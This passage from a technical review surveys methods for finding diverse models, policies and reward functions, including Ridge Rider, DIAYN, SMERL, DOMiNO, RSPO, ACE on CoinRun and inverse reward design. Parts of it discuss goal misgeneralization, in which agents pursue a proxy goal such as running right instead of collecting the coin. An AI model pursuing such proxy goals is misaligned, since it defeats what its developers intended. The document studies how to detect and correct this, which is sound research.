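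Near a saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle along an eigenvector by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ the eigenvalue. With α = 0.1, the factors are 1.1 for shape and 1.2 for background. If the weights start 0.001 from the saddle in each direction, the distances after 30 steps are 0.017 and 0.237. By the end of training, the background contributes more than 99.9% of the output. To learn the shape rule instead, the network would have to start hundreds of times farther along the shape direction than along the background direction, so training from new random seeds would rarely produce it.

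### How Ridge Rider works

Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Ridge Rider*, avoid this bias by choosing the direction of travel themselves. Their algorithm follows eigenvectors, which they call ridges, in these steps:

1. Find a saddle point. For a neural network, weights close to zero are usually a good approximation. For a simple policy, they look for one with a small gradient that acts as randomly as possible.
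2. Compute the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues and start a separate copy of the model along each. Each eigenvector can give two copies, one for each way along it.
3. Take a small step, recompute the eigenvectors, and continue along the one closest to the previous direction. This keeps the copy on its ridge as the ridge turns.
4. Stop when the curvature is no longer negative, the loss stops improving, or the direction changes too abruptly.
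5. Branch again from there, and keep a record of which eigenvector each copy took at every branching point.
6. When no direction of negative curvature remains, finish with ordinary gradient descent.

In the four-weight example, the copy that starts along the shape direction keeps u₂ and v₂ at zero and reaches the shape rule. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that two consecutive steps lower the loss if the gradient stays well enough aligned with the ridge and the steps are small compared with the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues.

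The order of the eigenvalues also suggests which branch ordinary training would take, because gradient descent near a saddle favors the direction with the most negative eigenvalue. But this applies only close to the saddle, and the paper's experiments tested where the branches lead, but not whether the order predicts the results of ordinary runs.

### Trees, levers and colored digits

The first experiment used small decision problems shaped like branching trees. An agent starts at the root, goes left or right at each fork, and receives a reward of 10 or −1 at the end. Several endpoints may give a reward of 10. On 20 random trees at each of four depths, from 4 to 10, Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the paths to a positive reward. With the same number of steps, gradient descent did not average more than 50% at any depth. Following random directions from the saddle also did poorly, so the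 eigenvectors were important.

These policies go to different endpoints, so they behave differently in the training environment. The experiment therefore shows that Ridge Rider can find several ways to earn a reward, but not that it can find goals that lead to the same behavior in training, like those in CoinRun.

In the second experiment, two players who had trained separately each chose one of ten levers and received a reward only if they chose the same one. The reward was 1 for seven of the levers, 0.8 for two, and 0.6 for one. An agent that trains with a copy of itself does best by settling on any of the seven, but two separately trained players who each pick one of those at random match a seventh of the time, for an average reward of 0.14. Picking at random between the two 0.8 levers gives an average of 0.40, and both picking the 0.6 lever gives 0.60.

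Levers with the same payoff are interchangeable, so their eigenvalues are equal and their order varies between runs. No other lever has a payoff of 0.6, so the 0.6 lever always appears in the same place. Ridge Rider compared the policies at each place in the order across 25 independent runs and chose the one that worked best with its counterparts from other runs. That policy chose the 0.6 lever and achieved the full average payoff of 0.6, without anyone specifying which levers were equivalent.

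In a third experiment, on handwritten digits, the digits a network learned to recognize first depended on the ridge it followed. Ridges with the most negative eigenvalues led to 0 and 1, and ridges beyond the thirtieth led to 8. The order of learning differed, but the experiment doesn't show that the finished networks used different rules.

The last experiment used a different version of colored MNIST from the one in the D-BAT tests. The network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. Color predicts it 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set.

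| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Perfect use of the digit | 75% | 75% |

Ridge Rider avoided the color rule in this test, but the researchers had modified it to follow only directions with similar curvature in both training sets, which requires knowing which set each example came from. Invariant risk minimization, an earlier method that looks for rules that work in several training sets, uses the same information and did better. The color rule also fits the training data about ten percentage points better than the digit rule, which makes the task more like the surgical ink example than like circles and squares.

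### Approximations for larger networks

Exact Ridge Rider needs the whole Hessian at every step. The network in the handwritten digit experiment had one hidden layer of 128 units and about 100,000 parameters, so its Hessian would have about 10 billion entries. Software can instead compute the product of the Hessian and a single direction without storing the table. By multiplying repeatedly, the approximate version of Ridge Rider finds some of the most negative eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. After each step along a ridge, it adjusts its current estimate e of the eigenvector, and λ of the eigenvalue, to reduce

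‖ He / (λ‖e‖) − e / ‖e‖ ‖²

which is zero when e is an exact eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The approximate version reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits. When the researchers kept the initial direction fixed instead of updating it, accuracy never rose above 90%.

Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems would need better ways to handle noise and find eigenvectors away from the extremes of the spectrum. An alternative rule with only moderate curvature at the saddle could therefore be hard for the approximate version to find.

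### Extending the search to games

In *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2022) adapted Ridge Rider to games in which each player has its own loss, so there is no single surface to descend. The players' updates can circle around each other, and the places where learning paths separate, called bifurcations, need not be near a saddle.

To find them, the researchers measure how fast two nearby starting points move apart during training. For a starting point ω₀ and a small displacement in direction d, they use

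λ̂ₖ(ω₀, d) = (1/k) Σⱼ log( dᵀ Jⱼᵀ Jⱼ d )

where the matrix Jⱼ describes how training step j changes a small displacement. Each term is the logarithm of the squared factor by which the displacement grows. In the four-weight example, the first terms would be ln 1.1² ≈ 0.19 for shape and ln 1.2² ≈ 0.36 for background. The average is a short version of a Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of how quickly paths in a dynamical system separate. The algorithm searches for a starting point where the largest exponent is high, sends copies off in the directions that separate fastest, and trains each one.

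They tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain in a single round by defecting. A player's loss is 1 if both always cooperate and 2 if both always defect. From 20 random starts, ordinary gradient descent always ended in defection, with losses of about 2. LOLA, a training method that accounts for how the opponent will learn, gave losses between 1.00 and 1.40. The new algorithm found both outcomes with either training method. When they branched from a random start without first searching for a bifurcation, every branch ended in defection.

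They also tried generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. On a small artificial dataset, starting points with higher exponents tended to give better groups of five generators. The best group modeled the data better than its best single member, which suggests its members had learned different parts of the data.

### Costs and assumptions

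| Method | Main cost | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | One full training run per model, in sequence | The rules use different inputs, and gradients at training examples reveal which |
| Teney and colleagues | Dozens of small classifiers and second derivatives | The shared features contain what each rule needs |
| Scimeca and colleagues | A diffusion model, then a group of classifiers | The generator makes combinations absent from its training data |
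| Parker-Holder and colleagues | Repeated Hessian products along every branch | Different rules lie along different ridges from the starting saddle |

The two gradient penalties need the least compute, and Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop. For photographs, they did this by training only small classifiers on top of a fixed network. They had not applied the method to entire large networks.

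Ridge Rider takes much more computation. In tests by Lorraine and colleagues, the original method of estimating eigenvectors needed 1,000,000 Hessian products to reach 91% accuracy on handwritten digits. Their own method reached 93% with the same number and 89% with 100,000. They point out that ordinary gradient descent easily brings the same network to 100% training accuracy.

A developer using any of these methods still needs outside information to choose a model. Teney and colleagues point out that their activity photographs and labels could equally belong to a task about places.

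## How are several distinct policies found for one reinforcement learning task?

Agents can solve many reinforcement learning tasks in more than one way. A simulated robot that earns reward for moving forward can walk or hop, but ordinary training returns only one policy. Researchers have developed several methods for finding others, often so that a robot has alternatives when its surroundings change. The methods differ mainly in how they define a different policy.

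### Return and state occupancy

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually with a discount on later rewards. Its state occupancy d(s) is the share of time it spends in state s. If the reward r depends only on the state, the average reward per step is

Σₛ d(s) · r(s)

Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same amount under every reward of this kind. If their occupancies differ, they earn different amounts under at least one reward function.

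In a small maze, for example, an agent spends one step at the start, one in either a north or a south corridor, and one in an exit room, where it collects a coin worth 1. A policy that goes north spends a third of its time at the start, a third in the north corridor and a third in the exit room. A policy that goes south has a different occupancy but the same return.

### DIAYN and distinguishable states

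Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which trains a set of policies, called skills, without any task reward. At the start of each episode, the program draws a label z at random. The policy network takes z as an extra input, so a single network can contain many skills. A second network, the discriminator q, learns to predict z from the agent's state. At each step the skill earns

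log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z. With two skills in the maze, one for each corridor, this reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the corridors and zero in the start and exit room, which both skills visit. If both skills go north, the discriminator can only guess and neither skill earns anything.

DIAYN compares states because some differences between actions have no visible effect. An observer can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. Training also rewards each skill for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly and is still recognizable must stay in states far from those the other skills visit. A simulated robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues caution that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making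 them meaningfully different.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied an idealized version of such methods and proved that every skill it learns is optimal for some reward function. But some reward functions have no optimal policy among the skills, however many skills the developer allows. The objective gives probability only to policies whose occupancies are as far as possible from the average occupancy, and surplus skills duplicate existing ones.

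### SMERL

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, added DIAYN's reward to a task reward, but only for policies that already perform the task well. Their method, SMERL, uses the reward

r(s, a) + α · B · ( log q(z | s) − log p(z) )

Here r is the task reward and α is the weight of the diversity bonus. B is 1 if the policy's return is at least R\* − ε, where R\* is the best return, and 0 otherwise. The margin ε defines a set of near-optimal policies much as it defines a Rashomon set. The procedure works as follows:

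1. Train one ordinary agent and use its return as R\*.
2. At the start of each episode, draw z from a fixed list and follow that policy throughout the episode.
3. Add the bonus to the task reward if the episode's return is within ε of R\*. Otherwise, use the task reward alone.
4. Update the policy network to increase this reward, and update the discriminator to predict z from the states visited.
5. In a new environment, run each policy for one episode and keep the one with the highest return.

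On a simple navigation task, nearly all paths from ordinary training went straight to the goal, while SMERL's six policies took distinct routes.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained five policies for each of three simulated robots, with ε set to 10% of the ordinary agent's return. They then changed the environment by adding an obstacle, briefly applying a force to a joint, or disabling some motors. The table shows the returns of the five policies for a one-legged hopper under increasing force.

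| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 663.9 | 658.0 | 612.6 | 630.0 | 630.8 |
| 50 | 667.5 | 617.6 | 602.4 | 622.6 | 632.1 |
| 70 | 376.3 | 585.0 | 617.9 | 612.4 | 630.0 |
| 90 | 191.0 | 547.1 | 632.8 | 605.4 | 635.2 |

Policy 1 performed best in training but lost 71% of its return at a force of 90. Policy 5 performed 5% worse in training, but its return hardly changed at that force.

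The half-cheetah had to reach a goal, and returns closer to zero were better. The best policy in training scored −72.3 there but −424.1 under a force of 300, where another policy scored −222.7. The worst policy in training, which scored −133.1, was the best under forces of 500 and 700. Its training score is probably outside the 10% margin, so withholding the bonus does not guarantee that every policy stays near-optimal. With an obstacle instead of a force, one policy was best at every height, so the alternatives did not help. All these figures come from one training run per robot.

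In a wider comparison over three runs, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training for every robot and every type of change. Some of the benefit came from having five policies to try, since five policies without a diversity bonus did better than one in every case except the half-cheetah with an obstacle. Giving the bonus regardless of return was usually no better than SMERL, but it did better when the walking robot's motors failed. Kumar and colleagues chose ε and α using a half-cheetah test with a low obstacle, so that test was not fully independent.

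Their theory covers a changed environment only if the best policy for the new environment earns a return within ε of the best possible in the original environment and follows the same path in both. A blocked route meets these conditions if a detour is nearly as good. Moving the coin in a CoinRun level does not, because a policy that goes to the coin takes a different path when the coin moves.

### DOMiNO

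Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, make near-optimality an explicit constraint:

maximize Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to R(πᵢ) ≥ α · v\* for every i

Here R is the return, v\* is the best return, and α is the fraction of v\* that every policy must reach. The first policy trains on the task reward alone and is used to estimate v\*. The others train on a weighted sum of the task reward and a diversity reward. If a policy falls below the required return, the program increases the weight on its task reward.

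To measure diversity, DOMiNO describes each policy by ψ, the average of chosen features φ over the states it visits. For robots, these features are joint positions and velocities. If they simply record which state the agent is in, ψ is the state occupancy. The diversity reward for policy i is

φ(s) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where j is the policy most similar to i. In the maze, a policy that goes north, paired with one that goes south, earns +1/3 in the north corridor and −1/3 in the south corridor. A second version multiplies this reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance between the two policies and ℓ₀ is the distance the developer wants. The reward then reaches zero at that distance and becomes negative beyond it.

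With α at 0.9, ten policies made a simulated walker stand in different ways, including on both legs, on either leg, with legs spread and while stamping. Zahavy and colleagues then changed the walker or its environment in five ways. They tried each policy for ten episodes, picked the best, and measured its return over 40 more. They repeated the experiment with 20 training seeds. DOMiNO's return matched that of a single ordinary policy under small changes and was 1.5 to 2 times as high under large ones.

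They also combined SMERL's rule for giving the bonus with DOMiNO's measure of diversity. The combination could produce useful sets of policies, but the bonus weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity with other numbers of policies.

DOMiNO found less variety in other tasks. *Trajectory First* (2025) tested it on navigation around obstacles and found that most policies took the same safe routes. When a robot had to press a button, all the policies in a set often used the same part of its body, but that part varied with the random seed, so retraining with new seeds revealed alternatives that the diversity objective had missed.

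### Reward switching and earlier policies

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, train policies one at a time, as D-BAT does with classifiers. The first comes from ordinary training. For each later policy, their method, RSPO, measures how unlikely an episode's actions would have been under each earlier policy πⱼ:

−Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

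Here aₜ and sₜ are the action and state at step t. If this value reaches a threshold for every earlier policy, the new policy learns from the task reward. Otherwise, RSPO ignores the task reward for that episode and rewards the new policy only for departing from the earlier ones. For example, if an earlier maze policy goes north with 99% probability, an episode through the north corridor scores 0.01 and one through the south corridor scores 4.6. With a threshold of 1, only the southern episode earns the task reward.

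The researchers switch between rewards because adding them together can pull the policy away from a good solution to the task. They note that a measure based on actions may favor changes that don't visibly affect the strategy. For harder tasks, they therefore add a bonus for reaching rewards that a model trained on earlier policies predicts poorly. They did not consider Ridge Rider suitable for complex tasks, because Hessian estimates can be extremely inaccurate there.

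One test was Monster-Hunt, a game for two agents. An agent gets a reward of 2 for reaching an apple. If both agents meet the monster together, each gets 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Over 20 rounds, RSPO found separate policies for eating apples, waiting together for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and chasing it together. Chasing it together gives the highest reward. Repeated ordinary training found only the apple strategy.

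This result is a problem for lists that contain only near-optimal policies. Ordinary training produces the apple strategy, which earns less than the chase, so a strict margin around the best return could exclude it. Zhou and colleagues avoid such a margin because the stable outcomes of a game with several agents can have very different payoffs.

On each of two StarCraft II maps, RSPO also found four visually distinct strategies in four rounds, while four ordinary runs found two.

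### MAP-Elites and grids of behavior

MAP-Elites requires the user to decide in advance which differences matter. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as a search for the best solution in every cell of a grid. For a robot design, the grid's dimensions might be height and weight. The search works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, measure their performance and features, and put each in the matching cell.
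2. Pick a stored solution at random and make a changed copy.
3. Measure the copy and find its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the time or computing budget runs out.

An empty cell at the end may mean that no solution has those features, or only that the search did not find one.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) used a map of this kind with about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. After the robot was damaged, it tested the most promising gait, updated its predictions for the others, and repeated this until a gait reached more than 90% of the best predicted performance.

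The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Ten intervals for each of six features already give a million cells. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small population of policies together. Their method, RePPO, starts from the score

Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp( −‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ² )

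where fᵢ is the quality of policy i, bᵢ lists its behavioral features, and ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. Two equally good policies count almost fully as two if their behavior is very different, but only as one if it is identical.

Training on this exact score can reward bad performance. With four identical policies, the weight on each one's quality is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so each can improve the score by doing the task worse. Negative weights made training highly unstable, so RePPO fixes the weight at one. Hedayatian and colleagues report that RePPO performed about as well as ordinary training on Atari games and produced much more diverse behavior.

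A large collection of behaviors can also reflect a single skill. In many MAP-Elites benchmarks, each policy moves to a different position. *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning* (Batra and Nikolaidis, 2024) shows that one policy can reach all of these positions if it takes the target position as an input and works with a standard planner.

### Diverse responses from language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the agent's path. Training often narrows the range of responses. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) attributes this to the usual objective, which combines high reward with closeness to the original model. A model can satisfy this objective by concentrating on a few high-reward responses, because it doesn't have to cover all the acceptable ones.

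Several methods add a measure of diversity based on meaning instead of wording:

- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a model to judge whether responses differ in meaning and combine this judgment with a quality reward. They report that this also improved quality.
- *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses the determinant of a table of similarities between responses. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 1 at a similarity of zero.
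- *SetPO* (2026) estimates how similar a response is to the model's other responses and gives more reward to unusual ones.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets diverse behaviour from uncertainty about the reward. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user wants answer A and a 40% chance that they want answer B. If the model gives two answers and only the better one counts, giving both A and B always satisfies the user, while giving A twice does so only 60% of the time.

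A diversity reward does not always keep a model exploring. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), language models talked to one another for long periods while training rewarded them for moving away from earlier topics and from each other's responses. Measured diversity rose substantially, but the researchers did not find a clear way to sustain broad exploration.

Apart from RePPO, these methods mainly vary a model's outputs, so they don't list hypotheses about how it will generalize. A model that gives ten different proofs of a theorem may follow the same rule in all ten. RePPO trains a population of policies and has also been applied to language models for mathematical reasoning, but its policies differ in whatever behavior the developer chose to measure.

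### Diverse behavior and diverse goals

A policy's behavior in training is weak evidence of its goal. In CoinRun, two policies that both seek the coin can jump over obstacles in different ways. A policy that seeks the coin can also make the same moves throughout training as one that simply moves to the right.

To see how this affects a diversity measure, suppose the coin in the maze is always in the exit room during training, and a later test puts it in the south corridor and lets the agent stay in place.

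| Policy | Path in training | Path with the coin in the south corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin, prefers north | start, north, exit | start, south, south |
| Seeks the exit, prefers north | start, north, exit | start, north, exit |
| Seeks the exit, prefers south | start, south, exit | start, south, exit |

The first two policies have different goals, but the squared distance between their occupancies in training is 0. For the two exit-seekers, it is 2/9, or about 0.22. DIAYN's discriminator could not distinguish the first two policies, and MAP-Elites would put them in the same cell. If RSPO had already found one, it would reject the other as a copy. These methods therefore favor a pair of exit-seekers with different habits over a pair with different goals.

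Diversity could reveal goals if the program measured it in environments where the candidate goals conflict. DOMiNO could still require a high return in training, but reward the policies for differing on levels where the coin has been moved. Those levels would serve the same purpose as the target data in DivDis and D-BAT.

Agents must receive no task reward on the extra levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agents then found it wherever it was in the level. Rewarding agents on such varied levels teaches them the intended goal, which helps the developer but removes the alternative goal from the list.

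One conflicting level may not be enough. When the coin is in the south corridor, the squared distance between the coin-seeker and the exit-seeker that prefers south is 2/9, the same as between the two exit-seekers. The exit-seeker that prefers south also passes through the coin by accident. Moving the coin between corridors would reveal the difference, because only the coin-seeker's final position would follow the coin.

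Accidents of this kind are common in CoinRun. In tests reported in *CoinRun*, an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin, because a script that only cycled through moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their trained agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

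A better test is to score each policy on both the true goal and a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the two goals conflict from levels where they don't. It measures the return for the proxy goal on the conflicting levels, but never uses that goal for training. A high proxy return on those levels distinguishes a policy that pursues the proxy from one that simply fails. A diversity measure alone would count the failing policy as another alternative.

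This test requires someone to name the candidate goals and build levels where they conflict. A broad set of unrewarded levels could expose a goal nobody had named, but it would also reveal many differences in habit and skill, which someone would have to separate from differences in goals.

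## Can the alternatives be expressed as rival reward functions?

A reward function only scores situations, so unlike a policy, it leaves out an agent's habits and skill. In the maze example, the two exit-seekers share one reward function, even though one prefers the north corridor and the other prefers the south. The coin-seeker has a different reward function.

Learning a reward function from experience is much like training a classifier. The agent's record contains situations that earned a reward and situations that didn't, and a network can learn to tell them apart. If the coin is always in the exit room during training, two kinds of situation never occur:

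| Situation | Reward in training | Coin reward function | Exit reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit room with the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor without the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor with the coin | none | 1 | 0 |
| Exit room without the coin | none | 0 | 1 |

This is the circles and squares problem again, so a developer can separate the two reward functions much as DivDis separates classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

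1. Record what the agent observes in the training environments, along with its rewards.
2. Let the agent explore new environments without any reward, and record what it observes there.
3. Train two or more reward functions that match the recorded rewards but disagree on the unrewarded experience.
4. Choose one of them or combine them, and train a policy on the result.

### ACE and the CoinRun test

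Stuart Armstrong and colleagues carried out this procedure in *CoinRun* with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), developed by the Oxford startup Aligned AI. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned in training to new environments, including ones where features that previously occurred together no longer do.

The company had also demonstrated the idea on images. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on photos of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to use brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that recognized the tanks. A person could tell which classifier recognized tanks by comparing the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most.

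For CoinRun, the researchers first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The ACE agent also trained on levels like these, then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right, received no reward, and saved the first 50 time steps of each level. Each saved example contained the last two images, to show movement, and a gray bar that encoded the agent's action. ACE used this experience to produce two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

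The researchers used these reward functions to train two agents. One maximized the average of the two functions. The other trained for 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, with the coin function as its only reward. A person could select that function with one bit of information, by looking at two images, one that scored highly under each function, and picking the one with the coin. The table shows how often each agent got the coin when its position was random.

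| Agent | Levels with the coin collected | Gain over the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that only moves and jumps right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. But the paper gives a single rate for each agent and doesn't show how much the rates vary between training seeds. The agent given the human's choice also had extra practice that the standard agent didn't have, on levels like those in the test. A useful control would have been an agent with the same practice but with the right-hand-end function as its reward.

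Extra practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin. The best agent still failed in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't report how an agent trained on the true reward would do in such levels, so those failures could come from a poor reward function or from limited skill.

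These rates are not comparable with those in the original CoinRun experiments. Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent missed the coin and still reached the end of the level, and their baseline was a policy that treats the coin as invisible. *CoinRun* counts every level in which the agent gets the coin, and its baseline is the script. According to a footnote on this difference, one of the original researchers considered the new scoring reasonable.

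The result is also hard to check independently. The paper describes ACE as proprietary and does not give its loss function. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Kahn (2023) reported that a patent was pending and quoted only the company's founders. No independent group seems to have published a replication. Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the failure of ordinary agents but did not test ACE. The classifier method of Daniels and colleagues is also called ACE, but the CoinRun paper gives too little detail to tell whether the two algorithms are the same.

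One of ACE's two reward functions represented the goal that the standard agent appeared to pursue, but ACE did not estimate which goal ordinary training would produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) addresses that question by predicting agents' preferences from their training history.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent could also ask for help whenever it is unsure what to do, without learning any reward functions. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this with an ordinary CoinRun agent. The agent asked an expert for an action when its action probabilities were unusually spread out compared with those in training. This improved its results even when it asked rarely. But it rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the right-hand wall,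 after it had passed the coin. The two ACE reward functions should conflict at the coin, where the agent has to choose between the goals.

An ensemble of reward functions can also help choose which trajectories a human should compare. A baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains several reward models from random starting points, then selects the pairs of trajectories on which their predictions vary most for a human to compare. As with query by committee, this doesn't help if every model has learned the same proxy.

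### Using the task reward to choose a subgoal

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns skills, called options, that it can combine to complete longer tasks. An option often ends when the agent reaches a subgoal, and that subgoal can be as ambiguous as a full task. If a robot learns to open a cupboard that always contains a red ball, its subgoal could be an open door or a visible red ball.

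*Learning Transferable Sub-Goals by Hypothesizing Generalizing Features* (De Mello Koch, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) uses D-BAT to train several classifiers for each subgoal. Each classifier provides the reward for a separate skill. A higher-level policy chooses among the skills to maximize the new task's reward, so the task reward guides the choice that a human makes in CoinRun.

They tested the classifiers on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose rooms look very different. The subgoal was to reach the bottom of a ladder. When the labels came from a single ladder, the best of six classifiers was roughly 20% more accurate than a single network, but an ensemble without the disagreement loss did equally well. The disagreement loss helped only when the researchers trained skills on the classifiers. The best skill from the D-BAT ensemble ended closer to the bottom of the ladder, but this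 advantage disappeared when the labels came from more ladders.

In a second test, an agent had to pick the right one of three keys, open a door and reach a goal. It had 15 skills, three versions for each of five subgoals. It learned to finish the task consistently, while two standard agents without the skills failed. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of rival hypotheses, because the researchers had also defined the five subgoals for the agent. They found that the version of the door subgoal the policy used most often was the one they intended. Choosing between versions this way works only if the new environment provides a reliable reward, which the agent lacked in the new CoinRun levels.

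### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function that a human designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes the designer checked it only in the training environment. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer never thinks about lava, because there is none in training.

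The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the type of ground the robot crosses. The probability that the designer really wants the weights w, after writing the weights w̃, is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp( β w · φ̃ ) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing w̃, and φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows w̃. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written.

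No reward function leads the robot onto lava in training, so the lava entry of φ̃ is always zero. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The formula does change the robot's beliefs about grass, because the weight on grass affects the robot's route in training.

The researchers tested this on maps with 5% lava. Their robot sampled several sets of weights from this distribution and chose a route that did well under the worst of them. It entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. This also worked when the robot saw only 50 numbers describing each location, with no label for lava. Avoiding lava was harder when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

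Inverse reward design assigns a probability to every reward function in a chosen family, whereas ACE returned two functions without probabilities. The family must contain a good approximation of the true reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sums they use may not include one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any family for which someone can specify a prior and approximate the posterior. In both versions, the probabilities describe what the designer wants, not which goal a network trained on the written reward would adopt.

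### Maximizing the average or the minimum

The CoinRun paper calls the agent that maximizes the average of the two reward functions "prudent". But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximizing an average is the same as planning with one averaged reward function, so the agent ignores how much the functions disagree. Their own robot instead maximizes the minimum reward across the functions.

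These two rules can recommend different actions. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point for each step. A shortcut takes two steps and crosses one patch of unfamiliar ground, while a detour takes six steps on familiar ground. One reward function has no penalty for crossing the patch, and the other subtracts 6 points.

| Route | Patch is harmless | Patch costs 6 | Average | Minimum |
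|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maximizing the average means taking the shortcut, while maximizing the minimum means taking the detour. If the patch carries a penalty of c, the shortcut has an average of 8 − c/2 and a minimum of 8 − c. Both rules lead to the shortcut when c is below 4 and to the detour when c is above 8, so they conflict only between those values.

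The gap widens when the reward function that penalizes the shortcut is unlikely. If its probability is 1%, an agent that maximizes the weighted average takes the shortcut for any penalty below 400. An agent that maximizes the minimum still switches to the detour at a penalty of 4, because it ignores probabilities. A single absurd reward function on the list could therefore control what this second agent does. The agent also has no protection against a danger that none of the listed functions penalize.

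Caution can also make an agent miss opportunities. If the patch might contain gold worth 20 instead of being harmless, the shortcut is worth 28 or 2, which averages 15. An agent that maximizes the minimum still takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize this problem and expect asking the designer further questions to be a better use of the uncertainty.

The worst case depends on where each reward function's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every total under the second reward function doesn't change how that function ranks the routes. But the shortcut is now worth 8 or 7 and the detour 4 or 9, so maximizing the minimum selects the shortcut instead of the detour. The shortcut's average is still one point higher. Tripling the second function's original values also leaves its ranking unchanged, but the averages become 7 for the shortcut and 8 for the detour, so maximizing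 the average now selects the detour. Both rules therefore need the reward functions to share a scale, and maximizing the minimum also needs them to share a zero point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points, including the robot's starting position and its average behavior in training. The training behavior worked best in their tests, possibly because the test maps were similar to the training maps. Another option is regret, the difference between a route's reward and the best reward available under the same function. In the original table, the shortcut has a regret of 0 or 2 and the detour a regret of 4 or 0, so minimizing the largest regret selects the shortcut, although maximizing the minimum reward selects the detour.

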